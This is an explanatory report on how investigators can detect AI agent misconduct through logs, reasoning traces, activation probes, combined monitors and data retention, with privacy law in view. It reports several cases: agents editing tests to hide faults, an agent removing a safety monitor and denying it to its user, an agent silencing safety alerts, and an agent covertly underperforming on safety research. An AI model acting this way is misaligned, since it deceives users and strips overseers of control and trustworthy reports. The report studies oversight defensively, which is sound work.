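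A harder test was to detect whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. The researchers gave Qwen 30 multiple-choice questions with the correct option marked, followed by one with a wrong option marked. When Qwen got the last question wrong, they removed the mark and checked whether its answer changed. A judge then had to tell from the description of one activation whether the mark had influenced Qwen. Performance improved during the first 100 steps of the autoencoder's training and then stalled, and none of the changes the researchers tried helped much.

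Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done under different conditions. They cite work by Karvonen and colleagues, who found that several activation-based methods were no better than reading the transcript at predicting whether changes to a prompt would alter a model's behaviour. If this holds more widely, activations might show that the billing agent favoured one method in its biased comparison, but not whether it would have tested the other more carefully without that preference.

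### Checking what the explanations claim

The language model that writes the descriptions can invent details. Chen (2026) found in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* that the standard training makes descriptions more useful for predicting a model's behaviour but also increases the number of unsupported details. The training rewards descriptions from which the activation can be accurately reconstructed, which does not guarantee that they are true. Bazzani and Mossing note that a describer could in principle satisfy the training objective by repeating the text that produced the activation.

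One way to reduce false claims is to have a language model reward true statements about the text and penalise false ones. Doing this briefly at the end of training improved accuracy substantially, but doing it throughout made the descriptions vague. Chen instead changed the training objective so that a description has to account for the range of activations it could fit, and reports that this limited the growth of invented details without making the descriptions less useful.

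Improvements of this kind are easiest to measure for claims that someone can compare with the text. A checker can look for an invoice that the agent is supposedly reading, but there may be nothing in the text to confirm or refute a claim that the agent wants to deceive its manager. A describer that has become reliable about invoices might still be unreliable about motives, which investigators most need it to get right.

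*From Correlation to Cause* (2026) summarises earlier findings that a description's general themes are more often supported than its specific details, and that claims repeated at neighbouring tokens are more reliable than isolated ones. Suppose the description of the billing agent mentions "hiding a fault from the Berlin auditors" at one token, and concealment at most of the tokens around it. If no auditor appears in the run, the investigator should disregard the detail about auditors and look further into the concealment.

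An investigator who controls the model can also change the activation. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude had to give the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The lens showed "spider", and when the researchers replaced that pattern with the one for "ant", Claude answered 6 instead of 8. A similar experiment could test whether a pattern associated with concealment had affected the billing agent's edit. The evidence would be strongest if removing the pattern changed the edit but removing an unrelated pattern of similar strength did not.

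Reading every token this way also takes a lot of computation. Bazzani and Mossing tried describing the average activation of a stretch of text, which needs fewer descriptions. Averaging helped reveal invented facts, because the sign of invention persisted throughout the false passage, but it stopped helping once the stretch was longer than the passage. It made a secret word harder to find, because the word showed up mainly at the start of the reply. A provider therefore has to know roughly how long a sign will last before choosing how much text to average. Taylor and colleagues still regard such advanced methods as too immature for broad safety-critical use.

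### Who can examine activations

Outsiders can examine activations only on open-weight models, so a customer of a closed API cannot train a probe or apply the Jacobian lens. Even Anthropic's public demonstration of the lens runs on open-weight models.

The billing company could feed its agent's log to an open-weight model and probe that model instead. The probe might classify the log using little compute, but it would be reading the open-weight model's activations as it processed the text. Any plan the agent computed but did not express would be missing from the input.

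A provider could run probes itself and return a score with each reply. The deployer could then set its own threshold, but it would not know what data the probe was trained on or whether the probe still worked after a model update. The deployer would need error rates measured on tasks like its own, and an outside evaluator with access to the model would be better able to measure them than the deployer.

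### The cost of keeping activations

Someone investigating an incident months later would ideally have the activations from the run, but storing them takes far more space than storing text. If each vector contains 8,192 numbers and each number takes 2 bytes, one layer produces 16,384 bytes per token, or about 164 MB over a run of 10,000 tokens. The text of the same run, at roughly four characters per token, takes about 40 KB, about a four-thousandth as much.

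| What the provider keeps for 10,000 tokens | Approximate size |
|---|---|
| One final probe score | 4 bytes |
| One probe score per token | 40 KB |
| The text | 40 KB |
| Activations from one layer | 164 MB |
| Activations from 100 layers | 16.4 GB |

For a million such runs a day, storing one layer's activations would take about 164 TB, and storing the text about 40 GB. Kramár and colleagues recommend saving activations to disk when developing a probe that reads a single layer, so that researchers can try many designs on the same data. That is practical for a fixed set of training examples, but saving activations for all of a provider's traffic would be far more expensive.

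A provider can avoid the storage by computing scores while the model runs. For an average, it needs only a running total and a count of tokens. For a maximum, it needs only the highest score so far. An attention probe looks harder, because each token's share of the weight depends on all the others, but Kramár and colleagues show that it can also update its score one token at a time. If token *t* has value *v*_*t* and attention score *a*_*t*, each part of the probe keeps two totals:

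*N*_*t* = *N*_(*t*−1) + e^(*a*_*t*) *v*_*t*

*D*_*t* = *D*_(*t*−1) + e^(*a*_*t*).

The current score is *N*_*t* / *D*_*t*, and the provider can discard each activation right after updating the totals. This also avoids a privacy problem, since a model that can reconstruct text from activations could recover customers' data from stored activations.

If a company stores a probe's score but not the activations, investigators can later apply a stricter threshold, provided that the company kept the number and not just whether the probe raised an alarm. They cannot examine another layer, train a probe for a different kind of misconduct or turn the activations into words. If they discover that the probe had learned to detect test files instead of concealment, they cannot compute a better score.

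Investigators can regain most of these options if the provider still has the same version of the model and the complete text of the run, including the instructions, tool results and full trace. Running the same tokens through the same weights reproduces the activations, apart from small numerical differences between computers. Keeping 40 KB of text per run and an old copy of the model is therefore much cheaper than keeping 164 MB of activations per run. If the provider has deleted the text or the model's weights, investigators have only the scores.

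## Comparing and combining the sources of evidence

A provider that has the log, the full trace and the activations from a run must decide how much to trust each when they disagree. Published error rates are of limited help, because most studies test one source at a time, on different models and different kinds of misconduct. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, tested several monitors on the same questions and compared written reasoning, latent reasoning and no reasoning.

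### Several monitors on the same questions

All the models were versions of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small open-weight model. One answered immediately and another wrote out its steps. Two more, CODI and SIM-CoT, used latent reasoning, taking vectors instead of words as their next input. CODI was trained to match the internal state that a model with written steps reaches just before it answers. SIM-CoT was trained the same way, but with a second model, called a decoder, that had to recover each written step from the corresponding vector.

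The researchers asked models mathematics and common-sense questions with and without a hint, a sentence in which the user suggested the correct answer. They counted a model as relying on the hint if it gave that answer only when the hint was present. If the hints had been wrong, a monitor could have caught nearly every case of reliance by checking whether the answer matched the hint, because the models rarely reached the same wrong answer without it.

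At first, hints lowered the latent models' accuracy on mathematics from about 56% to 30%. The researchers therefore trained every model further until it exploited the hints, and saved versions that relied on them to different degrees. A monitor saw only the run with the hint and had to judge whether the hint had changed the answer. The main monitors were a language model that was trained on labelled examples and read the available text, and a probe that read the activations at the answer. For the latent models, the researchers also translated the vectors into words, either with SIM-CoT's decoder or with a "logit lens", which shows the words the model's final step would score highest.

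Each score below is the chance that a monitor rates a random run that relied on the hint as more suspicious than a random run that did not. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect monitor 1. Each cell gives the score on familiar kinds of question, then on a new set. The familiar scores come from subtracting the reported changes from the new-set scores, so rounding may shift them by 0.01.

| How the model reasoned | What the monitor read | Mathematics | Common sense |
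|---|---|---|---|
| In writing | Reasoning and answer | 0.92, 0.89 | 0.68, 0.64 |
| In writing | Activations | 0.91, 0.91 | 0.81, 0.76 |
| Latent (CODI) | Answer only | 0.81, 0.81 | 0.78, 0.64 |
| Latent (CODI) | Vectors as words, logit lens | 0.89, 0.83 | 0.77, 0.63 |
| Latent (CODI) | Activations | 0.90, 0.87 | 0.91, 0.74 |
| Latent (SIM-CoT) | Answer only | 0.81, 0.78 | 0.79, 0.62 |
| Latent (SIM-CoT) | Vectors as words, logit lens | 0.89, 0.79 | 0.77, 0.57 |
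| Latent (SIM-CoT) | Activations | 0.90, 0.85 | 0.78, 0.53 |
| Not at all | Answer only | 0.87, 0.87 | 0.71, 0.67 |
| Not at all | Activations | 0.91, 0.90 | 0.94, 0.88 |

Ferreira and colleagues conclude that monitorability depended more on the task and on access to the model's internals than on whether the reasoning was written. On mathematics, the written steps were as useful as the probe because they often contradicted the answer. The answer differed from the last calculated step in 79% of runs where the model relied on the hint, compared with 4% of other runs. On common-sense questions, the equivalent sign was an answer that the reasoning never mentioned, which appeared in 26% of runs that relied on the hint and 7% of others. The sign was less common in hint-driven runs than on mathematics because the model could usually write a plausible argument for the suggested answer. Replacing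 the reasoning in these runs with reasoning from unrelated questions raised the text monitor's score from 0.68 to 0.82, which supports this explanation.

The vectors were harder to use. On mathematics, the logit lens often produced numbers from the calculation and was nearly as useful as written reasoning. On common-sense questions, it mostly produced unreadable fragments, and SIM-CoT's decoder repeated one uninformative phrase. The extra training meant to make SIM-CoT's vectors readable therefore did little to help monitoring.

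The probe was the best monitor in most settings, but it was trained on labelled examples of the same behaviour it had to detect. Providers rarely have such examples of covert sabotage. The probe's score for SIM-CoT also fell almost to chance on new common-sense questions, so good results on one set of questions may not carry over to another.

The study is better evidence about the value of access than about the danger of latent reasoning. It used one model with about a billion parameters, which the researchers trained to follow hints without pressure to hide that it was doing so. Earlier work found that removing the latent vectors does not reduce accuracy on common-sense questions, so the models may not have needed them there. A larger model could also write calculations that lead to the suggested answer, which would remove the contradiction that made the mathematics traces so useful.

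### When more evidence makes a monitor worse

Real monitors can do worse with more evidence, whereas an ideal monitor never would on average, because it could ignore anything unhelpful. A long trace may distract a monitor from a short command, and a plausible excuse may lead it to clear an action it would otherwise have flagged. The research that Science News covered points to the same danger.

In the AISI simulation described earlier, GPT-6.2 Astra's miss rate as a monitor of GPT-6 Astra rose from 19% when it was given only the actions to 51% when it was also given the full trace. OpenAI's system card does not explain the increase, and Exame reports that the card does not give the number of runs.

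If both percentages are rounded shares of the same set of violations, that set contains at least 37. With exactly 37, 7 were missed from the actions alone and 19 with the trace. Chance would rarely produce a difference this large if the runs were independent, so the decline is probably real, at least in that simulation.

Exame gives no false alarm rates. The monitor with the trace might have wrongly flagged fewer good runs than the action-only monitor, but this is unlikely to make up for its extra misses. On OpenAI's g-mean² score, it could match the action-only monitor only if the action-only monitor had flagged about 40% or more of the good runs.

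A plausible cause is that the two models share a blind spot. In AISI's earlier tests, GPT-6 Astra sometimes recognised that an action was out of scope but went ahead because it considered the action harmless or not explicitly forbidden, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. A monitor with similar judgement might flag the action when shown nothing else, but clear it after reading the model's excuse.

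However, a monitor from another developer might have accepted the excuse too. In the physics experiment described earlier, a false assurance that an answer was correct made seven monitors flag far fewer errors. To separate the two explanations, AISI would need to give the same runs, with and without traces, to monitors from several developers. If only OpenAI's monitors detected less with the traces, that would point to a shared blind spot, while a similar decline among all the monitors would suggest that the excuses are generally persuasive. OpenAI's temporary restriction on which models could process full traces would have prevented this comparison.

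The explanations also call for different remedies. A monitor from another developer could correct a shared blind spot, but if every monitor accepts the excuses, the provider has to change how its monitor treats them. The provider could have the monitor judge the actions first and then judge the whole record separately, and flag the run if either judgement is unfavourable. In AISI's test, this rule would have missed at most 19% of violations, provided the first judgement stayed the same. It would also have caught any violations that only the trace revealed, but with more false alarms.

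Zvi writes that monitors given both GPT-6.2 Astra's reasoning and its actions can still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape, although the model is better than its predecessor at evading monitors that read only its reasoning.

### The arithmetic of combining monitors

Suppose that two monitors each miss 20% of bad runs, and that a company investigates a run if either flags it. If their errors are independent, they both miss a bad run 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time. If they always miss the same runs, the second adds nothing and the combined miss rate stays at 20%. For two monitors with the same miss rate *m*, the combined rate is

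*m*² + *ρm*(1 − *m*),

where *ρ* is the correlation between their misses. A correlation of 0.5 gives 12%, three times the rate for independent errors.

Correlation also affects how much confidence a second flag should add. Suppose that 1% of runs are bad (odds of 1 to 99), and that each monitor flags 80% of bad runs and 5% of good ones. A flag is then 0.8 / 0.05 = 16 times as likely on a bad run as on a good one, so it multiplies the odds that the run is bad by 16, to 16 to 99, or a probability of about 14%. A flag from a second, independent monitor multiplies the odds by 16 again, to 256 to 99, or about 72%.

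If the second monitor only repeats the first one's judgements, the probability stays at 14%. A partly dependent monitor helps only slightly more. Suppose that, among runs the first monitor has flagged, the second flags 90% of the bad ones and half of the good ones. Its flag then multiplies the odds by only 1.8, and the probability rises to about 23%. If an independent second monitor did not flag the run, the probability would fall from 14% to about 3%.

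With independent errors, a company can use two monitors to catch more bad runs or to make its alerts more reliable, but a simple rule will not do both:

| Rule for raising an alert | Bad runs caught | Good runs flagged | Alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor flags the run | 80% | 5% | 14% |
| Either of two monitors flags it | 96% | 9.75% | 9% |
| Both monitors flag it | 64% | 0.25% | 72% |

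Two forms of evidence can fail for the same reason, so companies can't assume they are independent. An agent writes both its trace and its self-report, so whatever leads it to omit something from one may lead it to omit it from the other. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* notes that asking the models and reading their reasoning both fell short in AISI's cheating tests. Two monitors built on the same model may make the same errors even if one reads commands and the other reads reasoning. A network record and a language model's reading of the trace are more likely to fail for different reasons. AISI describes language-model monitors as working alongside traditional security and network monitoring.

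A company can measure how correlated two monitors' misses are by running both monitors on the same known bad runs and counting the runs that both miss. If each monitor misses 20% of 100 such runs and their misses are independent, both should miss about 4 of the same runs. If both miss 15, adding a third monitor of the same kind will probably help less than finding a different source of evidence.

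### One edited test, four sources

In the invented billing case, the agent changes a test's expected value instead of fixing the program. The company wants to know what the agent did, whether it knew the program was still faulty, and whether it meant to hide that.

The log shows what the agent did after the test failed. The agent tried several fixes, and its final edit changed only the expected value. The log also shows that the agent had received the failure message before that edit, which is evidence of what it knew. But the agent might have misread the tax rules and believed that the old value was wrong.

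In its short rationale, the agent claimed that it had corrected the rounding and updated the test to match. This claim is weak evidence by itself, but it becomes much more useful when the company checks it against the log, which contains no correction to the rounding. The company then knows that the agent gave its user a false account, though the agent could have done so out of confusion rather than an intent to deceive.

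The full trace is the strongest evidence of knowledge and intent. In it, the agent wrote that it would change the value to make the test pass and hoped nobody would check the result. If the agent had cited a new tax rule instead, the trace would support the innocent explanation, but the company would have to check that the rule existed.

Suppose the provider also has a probe for concealment, and the probe flags the edit. If the provider had thought deliberate concealment and an honest mistake equally likely, a flag from a probe with 80% detection and 5% false alarms would raise the probability of concealment to 94%. These rates must come from runs in which agents edited tests. If the probe flags 40% of honest test edits, the probability is only 67%.

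| Source | Act | Knowledge | Intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | Establishes the edit | Shows what information the agent had received | Suggests a motive through the order of events |
| Short rationale | Adds nothing reliable without the log | Leaves open whether a false account was a mistake | Raises suspicion if it contradicts the log |
| Full trace | Shows what the agent planned to do | Strong evidence when the agent states what it knows | Strong evidence when the agent states a purpose |
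| Probe | Does not establish what the agent changed | May detect that the agent recognised the fault, if trained for this | Changes the probability of concealment |

Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) reports a similar case involving OpenAI's own agents. A GPT-6 Astra agent was copying part of a software system from a reference version, and another agent had told it never to disable the safety monitor. When Astra handed the job to a subagent, it weakened this instruction to monitoring "as appropriate" to the reference code, and both agents then read the phrase as permission to remove the monitor. They also replaced the test that guaranteed monitoring with one that required the monitor to be absent. When the user asked whether Astra had removed the monitor, Astra said it had not.

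The changed code shows that the removal happened and that the denial was false. The original instruction shows that Astra had received the rule. The subagent's agreement does little to excuse the removal, because the subagent was working from Astra's weakened version of the rule.

Even so, OpenAI says it has no satisfying explanation for the behaviour. It does not know whether its models fail to understand why monitoring matters or have a specific tendency to evade it. It plans to examine their activations, rerun the agents from the same point, and test them on paired tasks. If agents removed an ordinary component in one task as readily as a safety monitor in the other, carelessness would be the better explanation.

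Paired tasks have revealed a problem that monitors missed. OpenAI researchers noticed that Astra abandoned working solutions and reported nonexistent obstacles during safety research. Zvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* quotes them as saying that most traces contained no obvious decision to underperform and that the monitors did not flag the behaviour as misalignment. The researchers then gave Astra matched coding tasks, presented either as safety research or as work on improving AI capabilities. Astra completed about 10% of the hidden requirements in the safety version and about 16% in the capabilities version.

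This comparison shows that the task description affected the work, which no single run could have shown. It does not establish intent. Marcus Williams, one of the researchers, says they have no evidence that the underperformance was strategic, and suggests that Astra may find such tasks suspicious but not want to refuse them openly. Telling Astra to be careful widened the gap by half, which fits his explanation but does not rule out others.

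### Cheap checks before costly ones

Most companies can't afford to apply every source of evidence to every run, but they can run a cheap check on everything and pass only suspect runs to a more expensive one. The billing company could start with a rule that flags any edit to a test when the program has not changed. A language model could then compare the new expected value with the tax rules, and a programmer could examine the cases it found suspicious. A provider could add a probe near the start and a monitor that reads the full trace later. Google combines a probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash in this way.

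The threshold for the cheap check matters because later checks never see the runs it clears. Take 10,000 runs, of which 100 are bad. A cheap check costs 1 unit per run, and a costly monitor, with 80% detection and 5% false alarms, costs 100. If their errors are independent, the results are:

| Arrangement | Bad runs caught | False alarms at the end | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costly monitor on every run | 80 | 495 | 1,000,000 |
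| Strict cheap check first (80% detection, 5% false alarms) | 64 | 25 | 67,500 |
| Lenient cheap check first (95% detection, 20% false alarms) | 76 | 99 | 217,500 |

The lenient check costs more than the strict one because it sends 2,075 runs to the expensive monitor instead of 575. It still costs less than a quarter as much as using that monitor on every run, and it misses only four of the bad runs the monitor would have caught.

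Shared errors can help or harm such a sequence. If the strict check and the monitor that follows it missed the same bad runs, the sequence would catch 80 instead of 64, because the monitor would catch every bad run that the check had flagged. But if they also raised the same false alarms, the monitor would remove none of the 495 false alarms.

A company also needs to test the cheap check on the runs it clears. Reviewing real runs at random is inefficient. The lenient check clears 7,925 runs, of which 5 are bad, so a random sample of 500 would most likely contain none. Planting known bad runs among ordinary ones gives a much better estimate of the miss rate, provided the planted runs resemble real misconduct.

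The last step is to get the alert to someone who can act on it. In another OpenAI incident, an agent based on GPT-6.1 Sol was collecting employee feedback from Slack and had been instructed not to post there. It first decided that the instruction did not cover automatic safety alerts, and its subagent agreed. The agent then reversed its decision, and the subagent emptied the alerts' recipient lists. Help Net Security reports that the monitor kept recording its findings but no human received them.

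Neither this incident nor the removal of the monitor received OpenAI's highest severity rating, the only one that pages its security team immediately. No automatic system stopped either run. OpenAI has since instructed its system for reviewing coding agents' actions to block attempts to disable monitoring. The company also plans to automatically terminate any workload that does not meet its monitoring requirements.

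## Storing reasoning text: privacy against later investigation

Investigators can compare a trace with a log, as in the billing case, only if someone has kept both. Companies have a good reason not to keep reasoning text, because it often contains more private information than the answers it leads to. But once they delete it, nobody can consult it when an incident is discovered months later.

### Private information in reasoning text

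In an invented example, a billing company passes a customer's complaint about a late fee to its agent. The agent replies in one sentence that it has removed the fee. Its trace might repeat the customer's name, address and account number a dozen times as it compares records. The agent might note that payments became irregular when a second name disappeared from the account, and infer that the customer had divorced. To reach the payment records, it might open a settings file and copy the database password into the trace. It might also draft a reply accusing the customer of paying late on purpose, then reject it as unfair. The customer sees none of this, and the guess about a divorce appears nowhere else in the company's files.

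An early study of the problem, *Leaky Thoughts* by Green, Gubri and colleagues (2025), tested reasoning models as personal assistants with access to private user data. Their reasoning traces often contained sensitive data, which attackers could extract with planted instructions. When the models reasoned for longer, their answers became more cautious but their traces disclosed more private data. OpenAI found that longer traces are easier to monitor, so a higher reasoning setting may both improve monitoring and expose more personal data. Developers can't easily fix this through training, because penalising names and passwords in the trace could also make the trace less useful for monitoring.

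### The August 2026 exposure

*Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, published in August 2026, measured how much private information had leaked. The researchers collected 6,708 agent sessions that users had posted on GitHub and Hugging Face with the encrypted reasoning blocks still attached. They recovered the text of 315,320 blocks and reported finding 367 items of personal data and 182 credentials, such as passwords and API keys (codes that give software access to a service).

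Much of the personal data belonged to people invented for benchmarks, but real users' sessions contained 62 API keys, 33 passwords, 24 access tokens, 7 private keys, 130 names, 36 postal addresses, 30 personal email addresses and 6 internet addresses.

Only 0.3% of the blocks contained anything sensitive, but a session had 47 blocks on average. The paper reports that 328 sessions, or 4.9%, leaked at least one genuine item. The genuine items listed above also add up to 328, so one of the two figures may be mislabelled, with items reported as sessions or the reverse. The paper's other totals vary depending on what is counted, and a language model did the labelling. The figures are therefore good evidence that published logs leak credentials, but weak evidence of how often they do. The researchers expect private logs to contain more sensitive material, since people seldom publish their most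 sensitive work.

The paper reports 704 items from genuine sessions, 64 of which appeared in the reasoning but not in the visible conversation. Some users may have removed these items from the visible text before posting it, but could not remove them from the encrypted blocks, which they could not read. Requests to clean up a session were a recurring cause, because the model reread the conversation and listed the secrets it had to remove, which put them into a new encrypted block.

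The cryptographer Matthew Green had reported a weakness in the blocks to OpenAI and Anthropic by May 2026. He writes in *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* that OpenAI called his report unreproducible, while Anthropic saw no security implications but said it might warn developers. Green inferred that each company probably used a single key for all its customers' reasoning.

After the August researchers reported their results, all the model providers acknowledged the report, and the researchers could no longer recover the text. For four recent models, including Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic now restricts the blocks to the account that produced them or a linked account. Anthropic does not say in its documentation whether this was a response to the paper.

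If an agent has seen anything private, the researchers advise users to remove all reasoning blocks from its log before publishing it. They also suggest that providers could send customers only an identifier for each trace. This would leave outsiders no block to attack, but it would conflict with zero data retention.

### Current retention terms

The table compares the API terms of OpenAI with Anthropic's *API and data retention*, both as they stood in November 2026.

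| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Standard period | Up to 30 days in logs used to detect abuse; at least 30 days for responses that customers store for later use | 30 days under the "standard" setting |
| Longer storage | When the law requires it, or when reasonably necessary to protect OpenAI's services or other people | Up to 2 years for flagged sessions; also when the law requires it |
| Zero data retention | For customers whom OpenAI approves | On request, separately for each organisation |
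| Main exceptions | Images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material; features that need storage | Flagged sessions; legal requirements; features that need storage |
| Most capable models | OpenAI may withdraw zero retention for a model from particular customers, with written notice | Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5 and their successors normally require at least 30 days |
| Mention of reasoning text | Absent from the examples of logged content, which are prompts, responses and derived data | Listed as a feature that can operate under zero retention |

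Anthropic also says on its page that it does not keep prompts and outputs by default, except for its most capable models. But it labels 30-day storage "standard data retention" in its console, and it told customers without a zero retention arrangement that its new 30-day rule changed nothing for them. These customers should therefore expect storage for 30 days.

In 2025, Google's usage policy for the Gemini API set a longer retention period of 55 days for prompts, contextual information and outputs. Customers of its cloud platform could apply for an exemption from abuse logging.

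Terms that promise to delete "prompts and responses" may not cover the reasoning trace, which is neither the customer's prompt nor the visible answer. Providers use encrypted blocks under zero retention, which suggests that they treat the trace as covered. Customers who need certainty should still ask for a contract that names reasoning text.

Some data can also remain stored under a zero retention arrangement. OpenAI may compute numbers from the text and keep them, encrypted, on its processors for up to 24 hours to speed up repeated requests. If an agent runs code in a container hosted by Anthropic, the container's data can remain for up to 30 days. Anthropic's consumer plans do not offer zero retention.

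Anthropic's Compliance API gives organisations access to transcripts of Claude Code sessions on employees' machines, and Anthropic keeps these transcripts for six years by default. So records of the billing agent's activity might last 30 days or six years, depending on which product the company running the agent uses and how it has configured that product.

### Stricter rules for the most capable models

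In June 2026 Anthropic made storage a condition of using its most capable models, which it calls Covered Models. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists Fable 5, Mythos 5 and their 5.1 and 5.2 versions, the latest of which joined the list on 9 November.

According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, some attacks become visible only when the company examines many requests together. For example, an attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping that one succeeds. Anthropic's staff cannot read the stored text by default. A small group of approved reviewers can read it through a controlled process, for example after an automated system flags a session. A log that the reviewers cannot alter records every access.

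Many businesses declined to use Fable 5 under this rule, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a widely cited reasoning test, also declined to run its verified tests on the model, to avoid exposing its private questions. The rule was meant to help Anthropic detect misuse, but it also left the public without an independent measurement of the model.

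Anthropic has since offered eligible customers temporary zero retention on the Fable models while it prepares a replacement system. OpenAI announced in August that it would continue to offer zero retention on its frontier models. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported the contrast between the two companies.

OpenAI's terms allow two exceptions. The company can require a customer to accept encrypted storage that OpenAI staff may read only if the law requires it. It can also keep content that its classifiers flag, and have people review it, to investigate or prevent severe risks. OpenAI must notify affected customers in writing before either change.

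### Data minimisation and access under EU law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information relating to an identifiable person. Its principle of data minimisation limits organisations to the personal data they need for a stated purpose, and its storage rule allows them to keep identifiable data only as long as that purpose requires. The law sets no general number of days. A provider that keeps every reasoning trace for a year must be able to explain why 30 days, or a selection of traces, would not be enough.

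Detecting serious misuse can be a legitimate purpose for storing reasoning text, but it does not justify keeping a whole trace. For example, investigators may need to know that the billing agent copied a password, but they are unlikely to need its guess about a customer's divorce.

That guess is probably personal data even though the customer never supplied it. In *Nowak* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that an examiner's comments on a candidate's answers are personal data because they express an opinion about the candidate. The court had held in *YS* (2014) that the legal analysis in a residence file is not itself personal data, although the facts about the applicant are. Neither case involved a language model, but by analogy, the agent's remarks about the customer would be personal data, while its general reasoning about the fee rules might not be.

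People also have a right to a copy of their data. The customer would normally ask the billing company, which decides why and how to use the data. The provider processes the data on the company's behalf, which is how Anthropic describes its role on the Claude API. But the company may hold the agent's reasoning only as encrypted blocks. The Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that a copy must reproduce the data faithfully and intelligibly, so sending the customer an unreadable block would probably not be enough. The company would have to ask the provider to decrypt it. Trade secrets can limit what the customer receives, but under the GDPR's preamble they should not lead to a refusal of all information.

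Deletion can also prevent a customer from using the right of access. If the agent's guess about a divorce led the company to refuse a payment plan, the customer might want to see the reasoning behind the refusal, but couldn't obtain it once both the company and the provider had deleted the trace.

The GDPR also gives people a right to have their data erased, with an exception for data that an organisation needs for legal claims. An organisation therefore has a much stronger case for keeping the traces of one suspected breach than for keeping every trace in case a breach emerges.

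### The 2025 preservation order

A court can override a company's deletion policy. In May 2025 a US judge hearing a copyright case brought by *The New York Times* and other publishers ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. The order covered chats that users had erased and data that privacy law might have required OpenAI to delete. OpenAI objected on privacy grounds, but a more senior judge upheld the order in June.

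OpenAI said that customers with zero retention were unaffected because it never kept their data. The duty to preserve new logs ended on 26 September 2025, under an agreement that the court approved the following month. OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already set aside. The court later ordered it to give the publishers 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, a decision upheld in January 2026.

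The case shows why a promise to delete data after 30 days is weaker than a promise never to store it. It also shows how broad a preservation order can be, since most of the people whose chats OpenAI had to keep had nothing to do with the dispute.

### The cost of deletion after 30 days

The OpenAI agent that broke into Australia's Medicare statistics portal opened the non-public files on 18 June 2026. OpenAI learned of this in August, between 44 and 74 days later. Under a hypothetical rule that records be deleted after 30 days, the agent's reasoning would have been gone by 18 July.

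The usual exceptions for flagged content would save a trace from routine deletion only if a monitor flagged the run or someone reported it within 30 days. They therefore work worst for incidents that monitors miss, which an outside victim often has to discover.

The benefit of longer storage depends on how long incidents remain undiscovered. Suppose that discovery is equally likely on any day, however much time has passed, and takes *τ* days on average. If a provider keeps traces for *W* days, the share of incidents whose traces still exist at discovery is

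1 − e^(−*W*/*τ*).

With an average delay of 60 days, storage for 30 days would preserve 39% of the relevant traces, 90 days 78%, and 180 days 95%. The amount of private text the provider holds at any time is proportional to the storage period, *W*. Extending storage from 30 to 90 days would triple that amount and double the share of incidents with surviving traces. A further extension to 180 days would double the amount of text but add only 17 percentage points to the share.

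Disk space is a minor consideration for a large provider. At the 40 KB per run used earlier, a million runs a day would produce about 3.6 TB in 90 days.

Storing reasoning text from a provider's own tests also poses much less risk to privacy. These tests produced several of the incidents of 2026, including the attack on Hugging Face. Their traces usually contain little customer data, so a provider could keep them for years. But if an agent breaks into someone else's system during a test, its trace may contain the victim's passwords or files and would need stronger protection.

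### Six designs for keeping less

There are options between keeping all reasoning text and keeping none. The table applies six designs to the invented case in which the billing agent changed a test to hide a fault.

| Design | What the provider keeps | Privacy it protects | What an investigator could not learn later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scan and discard | Any alert that the monitor raised | Everyone mentioned in the trace, once the scan ends | Whether the agent planned to hide the fault, if the monitor missed it |
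| Keep scores only | A number and a time for each run | The content of the trace | What the agent wrote to earn its score |
| Keep flagged runs | The full traces of flagged runs | People mentioned in runs that raised no alert | What the agent wrote in a run that the monitor cleared |
| Redact | Traces without names, account numbers or passwords | The identity of the people mentioned, where redaction works | Whose invoices the fault affected |
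| Hold encrypted copies under restricted access | Full traces that nobody can read without a key | Everyone mentioned, against routine reading by staff and against thieves without the key | Anything in the trace, if the holder of the key refuses or has lost it |
| Publish aggregates and delete the traces | Totals for many runs | Individuals, if the groups are large | Whether this agent was among the runs counted |

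Under scan and discard, a monitor reads each trace as the model generates it and raises any alerts, and the provider then deletes the text. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that the company's existing systems for customers with zero retention evaluate each interaction separately. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* argues that this is not enough to detect misuse spread over many sessions and accounts. The provider also cannot scan old runs again when it has a better monitor or learns of a new kind of misconduct.

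Storing only the monitor's scores solves part of this problem. Suppose a monitor raises an alert at a score of 0.8, and an attacker sends 500 variations of a request that each score 0.5, so none triggers an alert. If only 2% of ordinary requests score that high, 500 ordinary requests would produce about 10 such scores, and an account with 500 would stand out. The provider could tell that the account was unusual without storing any of its text, but it could not show a wrongly accused customer what had caused the high scores.

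Numbers such as token counts can also reveal private information. Green asked a model to perform a long calculation if a secret digit was 1 and a short one if it was 0. The visible answer was the same in both cases, but the amount of reasoning revealed the digit. A provider that keeps token counts alongside its scores should therefore restrict access to both.

Keeping only flagged runs preserves the text behind each alert, but most of the people who lose privacy are those whose agents did nothing wrong. In the earlier example of 10,000 runs, the monitor flagged 109, of which 9 were bad. The provider would keep the traces of 100 harmless runs, possibly for years, and delete the trace of the one bad run that the monitor missed. OpenAI's terms for encrypted storage allow the company to keep flagged content and a sample of requests for automated review, but a 1% sample would have only a 1% chance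 of including the missed run.

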